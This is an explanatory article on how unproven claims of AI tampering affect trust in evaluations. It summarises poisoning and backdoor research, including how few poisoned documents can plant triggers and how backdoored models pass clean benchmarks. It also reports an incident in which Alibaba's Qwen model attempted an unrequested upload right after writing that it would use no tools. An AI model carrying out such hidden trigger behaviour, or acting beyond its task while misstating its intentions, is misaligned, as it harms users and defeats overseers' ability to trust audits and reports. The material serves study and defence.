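# Unverifiable tampering claims and trust in AI evaluations

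## What is a tampering claim, and why might anyone believe one?

A tampering claim is a statement that someone secretly altered an AI model, its training data, or the test used to measure it, or secretly influenced the people who ran the test. Buyers and regulators often rely on evaluations they did not run, and a tampering claim casts doubt on those evaluations.

Suppose a company builds a language model that drafts discharge letters for hospitals. It hires an outside firm for an audit, which is an examination of a model by someone other than the team that built it. The auditors run the model through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models, and it scores well. They also review the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In this case, the use is drafting letters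 that a doctor will check and sign. The day after the model passes the audit, an anonymous account posts a claim that someone poisoned it.

Poisoning means placing material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. The post alleges a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or pattern. It claims that the trigger is the name of a drug, which the author does not identify, and that the letter will give the wrong dose when that name appears in a patient's notes.

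Nothing in the auditors' results contradicts the post, because a poisoned model would have earned the same scores as a clean one if they never entered the trigger. The person who wrote the post is the accuser, and the company, which now has to answer it, is the defender. The hospital must decide whether to switch the system on. A delay may save patients from harm if the post is true, but if it is false, someone has spent ten minutes casting doubt on an audit that took weeks. The second case raises the central question of whether a claim of tampering can do the same damage as tampering when nobody has tampered with the model.

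### Who makes the claim, and about what

In the familiar case, an outsider accuses a developer or an evaluator of tampering. The outsider may be a researcher, a rival, a former employee, or a user who saw something odd. Their motives range from public duty to commercial advantage, and an anonymous post rarely reveals the motive. Outsiders also tend to lack access to the training data and logs, so one who is right may be no more able to prove it than one who made the story up.

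Some people claim to have done the tampering themselves. A confession looks like better evidence, since a real culprit would know the trigger and could demonstrate the backdoor. But a confession is also easy to invent, and it offers notoriety or leverage. Banerjee, in an essay on attacks against the integrity of AI systems, observes that attackers have no reason to advertise and victims are reluctant to admit a compromise, so the most successful sabotage stays hidden. This is a reason to be wary of people who boast, but it also makes a short list of known cases weak evidence that tampering is rare, as any accuser can point out.

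Developers make tampering claims too. When a model fails in public, its developer can blame an intruder or a rogue employee. Sometimes the claim will be true, but the developer also holds most of the evidence, so outsiders must either take its word or persuade it to open its records.

Claims also differ in what the accuser says someone altered, and this largely settles where any proof would lie.

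| Target | What an accuser might allege about the hospital model | Who probably holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone planted documents in the web text that the company collected | The company, if it kept the data |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Someone edited the finished file before the audit | The company, and anyone with an earlier copy |
| Test questions | Someone passed the benchmark's questions to the company in advance | The company and the benchmark's maintainer |
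| Scoring | Someone changed the grading program | The auditors or the maintainer |
| Evaluators | The company paid the auditors to look away | The auditors and the company, in private messages |

A tampering claim can be about a model's weights without involving its training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an edit to fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could plant a backdoor in an AI agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands on a computer. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. Microsoft's researchers also found that leading AI agents could identify the anomalous edits, so such a claim may be easier to check than most if the person checking has the weights.

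The targets of tampering can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two routes to the same result, a coding agent that does what an attacker wants. A user who sees such an agent misbehave could correctly conclude that someone tampered with it but be mistaken about which target was poisoned.

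### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

People call a tampering claim unverifiable for different reasons. Sometimes no test could settle it. The post about the hospital model, for example, claims that something a person might type is a trigger. One working demonstration would confirm this, but no number of failed attempts would refute it, because the next input might be the trigger. Researchers have methods that look for backdoors without knowing the trigger, but detection is hard because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions (Microsoft, 2026).

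In other cases the claim could be tested, but the accuser withholds the necessary information. If whoever wrote the post knows the drug, they could name it, and the company could settle the matter in minutes by entering that name. An honest accuser may still have reasons to stay silent. Publishing a working trigger would let anyone use it, and an employee may fear that the details would identify them. But a bluffer would give the same reasons, so the hospital cannot tell whether the claim is untestable or the accuser could resolve it by sharing what they know. A company can also withhold evidence by keeping its training data and logs private, which may leave an honest accuser with no way to make the case.

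Other tests cost too much to run. The company could comb through everything it trained on, or retrain the model on data it has checked and compare the two models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that web-scale datasets are the hardest to vet and that undoing the damage may require retraining from scratch. The accuser doesn't pay for these tests, and whether they are too expensive depends on who does. A government might be able to fund one where a hospital could not.

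The remedy depends on why a claim has not been verified. If the only obstacle is the expense of the test, funding it settles the claim. If someone is withholding the trigger, they might disclose it through a confidential channel. Neither remedy helps if nobody knows how to run the test.

### Why a bare claim is plausible

Few people would believe the anonymous post if poisoning a large model looked impractical, as it did for some time. Researchers generally assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would require more poisoned text, eventually an unrealistic amount.

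*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) undercut that assumption. Researchers from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the weights). At the standard setting, each model trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every configuration three times.

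The researchers trained the model to produce gibberish, a harmless behaviour, whenever it met the trigger. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of its output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

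In smaller experiments, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a model on a smaller set of examples. When the team used it to plant compliance with harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

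The study has important limits. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant, and a wrong dose for one particular drug is much more specific. Anthropic's summary says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, some of which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

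The number has spread more widely than these qualifications. Within a week, Nolan (2025) told readers of the business magazine *Fortune* that 250 bad documents can secretly produce a backdoor. More than a year later, the summary at the top of Anand's (2026) *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* put the requirement at "fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". A reader who remembers only that line will find the post about the hospital model quite believable.

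*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 study, tested whether poisoning could plant a more dangerous behaviour, issuing a command that would run an attacker's program on the user's machine. The team poisoned the initial training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. When poison made up 0.1% of the initial data, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts containing one type of trigger, and on 10.5% of prompts containing another. So a harmful backdoor can survive clean later training, at least in models of this size.

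That dose, however, is roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the finished agents never issued the command in any of the five runs. With 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued it on 1.4% of prompts. Each of these low-dose results comes from a single training run, so they are noisy, but they are direct evidence against treating 250 documents as enough for any behaviour a poisoner might want.

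The same experiments show why the hospital's audit offers little reassurance. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a separate test of ordinary command-line requests, the finished agents never issued the malicious command. Hu and colleagues conclude that capability tests on clean inputs give no sign of the backdoor. We should therefore expect the company's model to score well whether or not the accuser is right.

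A poisoner must still get documents into the training data, and the evidence on this step supports the accuser less. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text posted as comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters developers use to discard poor material. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so a poisoner who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try nearly 200,000 pages. The researchers consider that feasible with automation. Their estimate rests on simulated comments and one openly published set of filters, and the large developers may collect and clean their data differently.

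They also trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the poison shifted preferences by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors grew stronger as models grew. The results may conflict because learning a general preference differs from learning a fixed command. Neither team trained a model close to frontier size, so people alleging tampering and people denying it can each cite a real trend.

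People other than the original developer can tamper with a model, and many users run copies that strangers have modified. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) described in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* how poisoned copies could reach users through leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by benchmark score or users' votes. They built poisoned models of four types, covering text generation, text embedding (turning text into numbers for search), speech and images, and showed that these models could keep competitive rankings while hiding harmful behaviour. Of the 24 leaderboards they examined, 17 disclosed their evaluation data and 13 accepted outside submissions.

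A backdoor in a modified model could reach many people. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, modified versions accounted for about 38% of a month's downloads of text-generating models in spring 2025. One individual's compressed copy of a Microsoft model was downloaded 304,000 times in May 2025, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's original. None of this shows that any particular model on a leaderboard carries a backdoor. A developer's most natural reply to an accusation is to point to a high ranking, but that reply is weaker because a poisoned model could have earned the same ranking.

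## What has happened when such claims were made?

Few real accusations have ended in a clear verdict. One of the best documented began on 26 October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Cohere later released its evidence, so outsiders could examine each part of its account separately.

### The Qwen upload

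The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and run it on their own machines. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, it was downloaded more than three million times in about two months. Many companies choose such models because they expect their data to stay on their own systems. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* set out to challenge that expectation.

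Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's benchmark of security-analysis tasks for AI agents. The task was to write a detection rule, a pattern that security software uses to flag malicious downloads. According to Constantin (2026), *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket (a named container for files) in Beijing. Just before the upload attempt, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The request failed because the test environment had no route to the internet. Antipov (2026), in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*, points out that the file held only an artificial test string and no confidential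 data.

Cohere reported the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests. When Cohere reran the same prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule. The company did not accuse Alibaba of planting anything, and Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that it could not determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that the suspicion of espionage came mostly from the public reaction and that researchers soon dismissed it as unlikely.

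Cohere had a commercial interest in the story because it competes with Qwen and sells its own models to businesses and governments. Its post promoted those models and asked governments to clarify whether limits on Chinese AI apply to copies that officials run on their own machines. That is a reason to check the evidence. After developers asked for more, Cohere made some checking possible by releasing raw traces (records of what the model wrote and did) and a script for reproducing the behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic who read the traces found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

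The leading innocent explanation is a habit left over from training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated work environments and reward them for completing tasks. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* that if Alibaba's simulators routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said that his company's models had also picked up strange habits in simulators. The explanation fits both the meaningless test string and the Alibaba address, but it is still a conjecture, and Alibaba is best placed to check it. According to Cornelißen, the company had not answered questions from the news outlets VentureBeat and The Register by 27 October.

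### Attempt, destination, transfer and intent

"The model tried to send a file to Beijing" can suggest four different things, and the evidence for them varies widely. The distinctions used here come from a security newsletter, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026).

| Claim | Evidence | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempted an upload that nobody had requested | Cohere's logs and the trace it released | Well supported, though it rests on one company's records |
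| The model was aiming for one fixed destination | Replays by the security company Check Point produced many destinations | Weakened |
| Data reached the server | Cohere's test environment blocked the request | No known transfer |
| Someone intended the behaviour | Nothing direct; a training habit would also explain it | Open |

The evidence on destination comes from Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days after Cohere's post. Check Point gave the model its own recorded command, cut off after the test string and before the address, and had it complete the command 64 times. Wes reports that the completions contained 52 distinct host strings (the part of an address that names a server), some of which were invalid or looked like local network addresses. If someone had trained the model to send data to one particular server in this situation, we would expect that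 server to appear far more consistently. A backdoor with varying destinations remains possible, but that explanation is more elaborate and no separate evidence supports it.

VentureBeat could not find the original bucket, though it may have existed at the time of the test. A missing bucket makes deliberate espionage less likely. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) notes that the behaviour could still be harmful, because someone else could claim the unused address.

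The 64 replays do not measure how often the behaviour begins. They start after the model has started a tool call and written half of an upload command, so almost any sensible continuation will contain an address. Cohere's follow-up tests have the same weakness, because the company supplied the start of a command and sampled hundreds of completions. When it added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, according to Constantin. The 92% figure describes how the model finishes a download command. A tester has to start from the original request to measure how often a model tries to access the network when someone asks it for a detection rule.

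Reproducing a rare behaviour takes many calls. If each call independently has probability *p* of producing the behaviour, the probability of not seeing it in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). With *p* at one in 100,000, *n* is about 300,000. Sixty-four fresh calls would have had about a 0.06% chance of producing the behaviour, so Cohere's re-run was almost certain to be clean whatever the cause.

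Even 300,000 calls may be too few. Cohere reported a rate of "fewer than" one in 100,000, averaged over all its tests, so the rate on this task could be quite different. If the estimate rests on a single event, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one fortieth of the observed rate to between five and six times it. At the bottom of that range, a tester would need about 12 million calls. An honest accuser could therefore see the behaviour once and never reproduce it, and a defender who made 300,000 calls without seeing it would have good evidence only that it is rare.

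Even rare behaviour can matter in a heavily used service. Cohere calculated that one handling 10 million agent actions a week might see up to 100 such attempts. Wes recommended withholding broad autonomous authority from the model until the behaviour is investigated, and Cornelißen advised blocking agents' outgoing connections by default. Both measures make sense whether the behaviour comes from a backdoor or is unintended. Banning Alibaba's models for sabotage would require evidence of intent, which nobody has produced.

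### The Llama 4 rumour

Cohere had a solid observation but declined to make an accusation, whereas the rumour about Meta's Llama 4 models was a specific accusation with little evidence. Shortly after Meta released the models in April 2025, a post spread from a Chinese-language forum. Its anonymous author claimed to have resigned from Meta and alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training to raise the scores. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, publicly denied that the company had trained on test sets. Outsiders could not check either statement, because the author offered no documents and Meta did not open its training data.

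The rumour gained credibility from a discrepancy that outsiders could check. Meta had advertised a high position on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the one it released. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. His account confirms that the published scores were misleading, but the allegation that Meta trained on test sets remains unresolved.

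### Poison Fountain and the Pravda network

In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, an anonymous project whose organisers said they wanted to damage AI systems. They asked website owners to help feed faulty code to the programs that collect training data. A person involved told The Register that the group had five members, some of whom worked for large American AI companies. The project was a response to the 2025 finding that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model.

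The organisers confessed to trying to damage models, and the material they offered to website owners supports this. They did not point to a model they had damaged, so the reported evidence doesn't show whether any model was affected. A developer cannot easily rule out an effect either, because ordinary coding mistakes are common in both training data and models' output. The organisers' claim to be industry insiders was also hard for outsiders to check.

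Estimates differ on how much the Pravda network, a pro-Russian influence campaign, has affected AI chatbots. The network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. They publish so much, for so few human readers, that researchers suspected the material was meant for AI systems. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated them about 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower estimate in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was doubtful.

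The two percentages come from different questions. NewsGuard chose stories the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts imitated users trying to get false content. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda appeared mainly on obscure topics, where a search turned up few reliable sources. They concluded that the references were due more to a shortage of good information than to successful manipulation.

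Neither figure shows that Pravda poisoned a model in the sense of changing its weights. A chatbot with web search can repeat an article it found seconds earlier, and the same model would not repeat it with search switched off. The network's existence and output are well established, but the extent of its influence is disputed and its effect on training is unproven. News coverage nonetheless spread the 33% figure widely as evidence that Russian propaganda had "infected" chatbots.

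### xAI's unauthorized modifications

Sometimes the developer makes the tampering claim. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. In February, after users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had similarly blamed the change on an employee who had not asked for approval.

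Someone almost certainly altered Grok's instructions. In February users got Grok to reveal the text, and in May thousands of people could see its strange replies. The claim that the change was unauthorized is much harder to check, because only xAI knew who had made the change and who, if anyone, had approved it. In May the company did not name the person responsible. ByteDance, by contrast, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training.

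xAI did act on its own claim. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to require further review before employees could change them, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. Publication makes it easier to spot an odd instruction, provided that the published text matches the one in use.

### Two governments and their suppliers

Governments can act on a suspicion without proving it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip designer, to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. A hardware backdoor usually means a hidden way to reach or control a device remotely. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and statements it attributed to American experts about Nvidia's ability to locate chips or shut them down. It did not present a technical finding that the H20 contained such a feature. Nvidia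 denied the allegation, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

The exchange neither confirmed nor refuted the allegation. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on it. We cannot attribute this to the allegation alone, because China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips.

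The US government treated an American company, Anthropic, with similar suspicion. Anthropic had refused to drop its ban on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Several agencies stopped using Claude within days.

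Anthropic sued in March. In court, the government argued that the company might disable its model or change how it behaved during a military operation if it believed the armed forces were crossing its limits. This claim concerned future tampering, so inspecting the current model could not refute it. The government could point to a real dispute, but a supplier's open refusal of certain uses does not show that it would sabotage others.

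Responding to the government's fears, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, told the court that the company could not access a model deployed on the military's systems and had no backdoor or remote kill switch. He said any update would need approval from the government and its cloud provider. If the records of those systems confirm this, his answer is strong for the copy already in place but weaker for the next version, because the military would have to accept that version without seeing everything that went into its training.

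The first court rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in a federal court in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under a different law while it considered the company's challenge. Both rulings were interim, and neither established that Anthropic had altered a deployed model or planned to.

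## Does an unproven accusation lower trust?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether an allegation of tampering, or of test questions leaking into training data, changes how much people trust an AI model, an audit or a benchmark. In a simple experiment, researchers could give several hundred hospital managers the same audit report, show half of them the anonymous post about a poisoned model as well, and ask everyone whether they would switch the system on. The existing evidence comes from other fields, mainly elections and stock markets, and from two experiments on AI in which the bad news was true.

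### When the bad news about an AI system is true

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot a harmful aim and had 488 people ask it for advice. Some participants saw warnings that named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the wording and explained what the chatbot was steering them towards. Their beliefs moved 78% less in the chatbot's direction than those of people who saw no warnings, and they rated it as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned. So people rate an AI system lower when they learn that it has a hidden purpose. But the chatbot was manipulative in every conversation and the warnings pointed to evidence on the screen, so we can't infer from this result how people treat a warning about an honest system.

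In the second experiment, reported in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues showed 163 people in the UK an animated ride in a self-driving car. The ride ended with a malfunctioning dashboard, and the researchers told participants that a cyber attack had caused it. Average trust in the car fell from about 80 to 34 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the company behind it from about 70 to 33.

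Before the ride, participants read a review that rated the car's readiness for cyber attacks at 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of five. Those who saw one of the two higher ratings trusted the company more at first. After the attack, the rating made no measurable difference to trust, but the company's response did. Average trust in the company ended between 44 and 54 among people who read that it had responded well, and between 16 and 21 among those who read that it had responded badly.

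An audit result is a little like that star rating, since people consult it before anything has gone wrong. If the pattern carries over, a good audit raises trust in a developer at first but does little to protect that trust once something goes wrong. Each combination of rating and response had fewer than 30 participants, though, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest protective effect. These participants also saw the car malfunction, and an accusation alone would probably reduce trust in a company much less.

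### Claims of election fraud

Elections are a better match for unproven claims. Like the hospital, voters rely on a result they did not produce and cannot check alone, and accusers allege that someone secretly interfered with it.

After the 2018 US midterm elections, several prominent Republicans, including President Trump, alleged voter fraud without evidence while officials were still counting votes. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021) used these politicians' tweets in a survey experiment with 4,283 Americans, reported in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*. They randomly assigned each person to see non-political tweets, four tweets alleging fraud, eight tweets alleging fraud, or four tweets alleging fraud followed by four from news organisations correcting the claims.

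Everyone then answered seven questions about the election, such as whether officials had managed the count fairly. The researchers combined the answers into one score and compared each group with the people who had seen non-political tweets. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

| What people saw | Change in confidence, all respondents | Change in confidence, Republicans |
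|---|---|---|
| Four fraud tweets | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Eight fraud tweets | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| Four fraud tweets and four corrections | −0.09 | −0.18 |

A fall of 0.15 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. That is a small change, but only four tweets produced it. Among people who approved of Trump, eight tweets lowered confidence by 0.34 standard deviations. Democrats showed no significant loss after either four or eight tweets, although the gap between the parties was measurable only among people who saw eight.

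The tweets also mainly damaged confidence in the things they questioned. Berlinski and colleagues found no measurable change in whether people thought ballots were secure from tampering, which the tweets had not questioned, and almost none in support for democracy. Other researchers found a wider effect on 7 November 2020, when they showed some of 991 online workers a news story in which Trump accused Democrats of trying to steal the presidential election. About 41% of those readers thought elections make the government pay a great deal of attention to the public, compared with 50% of people who read an unrelated story. Their support for democracy was also about four percentage points lower. The timing may explain some of the difference between the studies, because the country was in the middle of a real dispute over who had won.

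All of these claims came from Republicans. In *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, Lyons and Workman (2022) tested accusations from both parties. They gave 2,111 people mock local news articles about an odd but real-sounding drop in the number of voters who skipped the lesser contests on the ballot, from 71,498 in 2004 to 550 in 2020. In some versions an elected official only pointed out the drop, while in others the official said the opposing party had programmed voting machines to switch votes.

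The explicit accusation made people more likely to believe that the other party had rigged the machines. It generally failed to persuade members of the accused party, but it lowered confidence in elections among members of both parties. Lyons and Workman suggest that such claims may increase general cynicism even among people who don't believe the particular story. This may be the most worrying result in the election research for AI evaluations, because a hospital manager could dismiss the anonymous post as nonsense and still lose some faith in audits.

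The version that only hinted at wrongdoing had no measurable effect. Lyons and Workman caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the hint was so mild that participants may not have noticed it. Cohere's account of the Qwen upload didn't accuse anyone of planting anything, but many readers still inferred espionage.

### Do corrections repair the damage?

The fourth group in the 2018 experiment, which saw corrections as well as the fraud tweets, lost less confidence than people who saw the tweets alone, but the difference of 0.055 standard deviations was too small to distinguish from chance. This result is the basis for the widely repeated finding that fact-checks did not measurably repair the damage, but the estimate is imprecise. The standard error that Berlinski and colleagues report implies a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.14, so the corrections could have done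 nothing or reversed nearly all of a 0.15 loss. They did measurably raise confidence on two of the seven questions, including whether everyone entitled to vote had been able to. The group's confidence still ended below that of people who had seen no accusation, so a complete repair is unlikely. Among Republicans, the corrections made almost no difference.

A later experiment separated belief in a specific claim from general confidence. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues studied the 2022 election for governor of Arizona. The losing candidate, Kari Lake, and her allies falsely blamed ballot-printing problems on a conspiracy targeting conservative areas of Maricopa County. In December 2022, 2,896 Americans read either a fact-check of this claim or an article about birdwatching.

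The fact-check reduced belief that only conservative areas had problems by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, and about 0.11 points of that effect remained in a follow-up survey the next month. But people who read it were no more confident in the 2022 or 2020 national elections, and they did not think fraud was any rarer. These null results are fairly precise, since the confidence interval for the 2022 election excludes an improvement of even 0.01 points. Confidence may not have risen partly because about half the participants had already given the highest possible rating.

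Broader corrections may do better. Carey and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which six fact-checks of Trump's claims, three of them about American elections in general, did raise confidence in the 2020 result. Suppose the company behind the hospital model learns which drug the post meant, enters the name in front of witnesses and gets the right dose every time. The Arizona result suggests that this could refute the post without restoring confidence in the audit. To restore confidence, the company might also have to show how it protects its training data and weights from tampering in general.

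### When the accused alleges tampering

A false claim of tampering can also protect someone from true evidence. For example, a politician caught making an offensive remark can call the recording a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Political scientists measured the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four retired politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others read a statement the researchers had written, in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another, the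 politician blamed political opponents.

When the scandal was reported in text, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician compared with silence, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of people who read a false denial. Support also rose among supporters of the other party, so the tactic did not depend on party loyalty. False denials raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. They did not clearly outperform a plain denial that didn't mention fakery, so some of the gain may come from disputing the accusation at all.

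The denials mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in support in three of four tests. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, the statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted a smaller benefit from denying videos because people think video is harder to fake. Uncertainty protects a liar less when the audience has watched the event. The wording may also have contributed, because the denials of text stories called them false, while the denials of videos made the bolder claim that somebody had created a deepfake. Video generators have improved greatly since 2022, so denying a video may work better now.

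It is less clear that the denials worked by changing what people believed. Early versions of the survey found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. When the researchers asked more directly whether the politician had really said the words, the denials lowered belief from 44% to about 35%. The false denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence.

The researchers also tested a fact-check in one experiment. The gain in support, which had been only 0.08 standard deviations, disappeared after participants read that the politician's denial was false. But discrediting one person's statement is easier than rebuilding confidence in an institution, which the fact-checks about elections had to do.

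An AI developer could also seek a liar's dividend by falsely disputing real evidence. If users post screenshots of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, its developer can say that the users faked them or that an intruder altered the model. Screenshots are like text reports of a scandal, because anyone can make up a false one. A prompt that makes the model repeat the advice in front of an independent tester is closer to video evidence. Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce for a tester, so the developer can deny it more easily.

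### Two accusations that moved share prices

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they act on a false accusation. Two reports about technology companies show how investors reacted before anyone could check the claims.

On 4 October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had arranged for factories to plant tiny chips on server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American hardware company. The magazine said the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed people but did not produce an altered board. Supermicro's shares fell about 41% that day, reducing its value by more than $400 million. The next day, shares in Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker that said it did not buy from Supermicro, fell about 15% in Hong Kong.

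Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied Bloomberg's story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. In December Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware, though testing some boards cannot rule out implants on the others. Bloomberg stood by its story and published further allegations in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the implants, so the central claim remains unproven.

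The fall probably overstates what an accusation would do to a healthier company. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Supermicro's shares that August because the company was late with its accounts, so investors already had a reason to be nervous. Investors may also sell because they expect others to sell, even if they doubt the story. Customers seem to have been calmer, as Supermicro's sales rose slightly in the financial year that ended in June 2019, to about $3.5 billion. By early 2020 its share price was above its level before the report.

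The other report had a stronger basis and a smaller effect. On 25 August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, alleged that attackers could crash heart devices made by St. Jude Medical or drain their batteries. It did not claim that anyone had done so. The security company MedSec had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of the manufacturer, in return for a share of any profit. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% that day. The fall might have been larger if Abbott had not already agreed to buy St. Jude at a fixed price.

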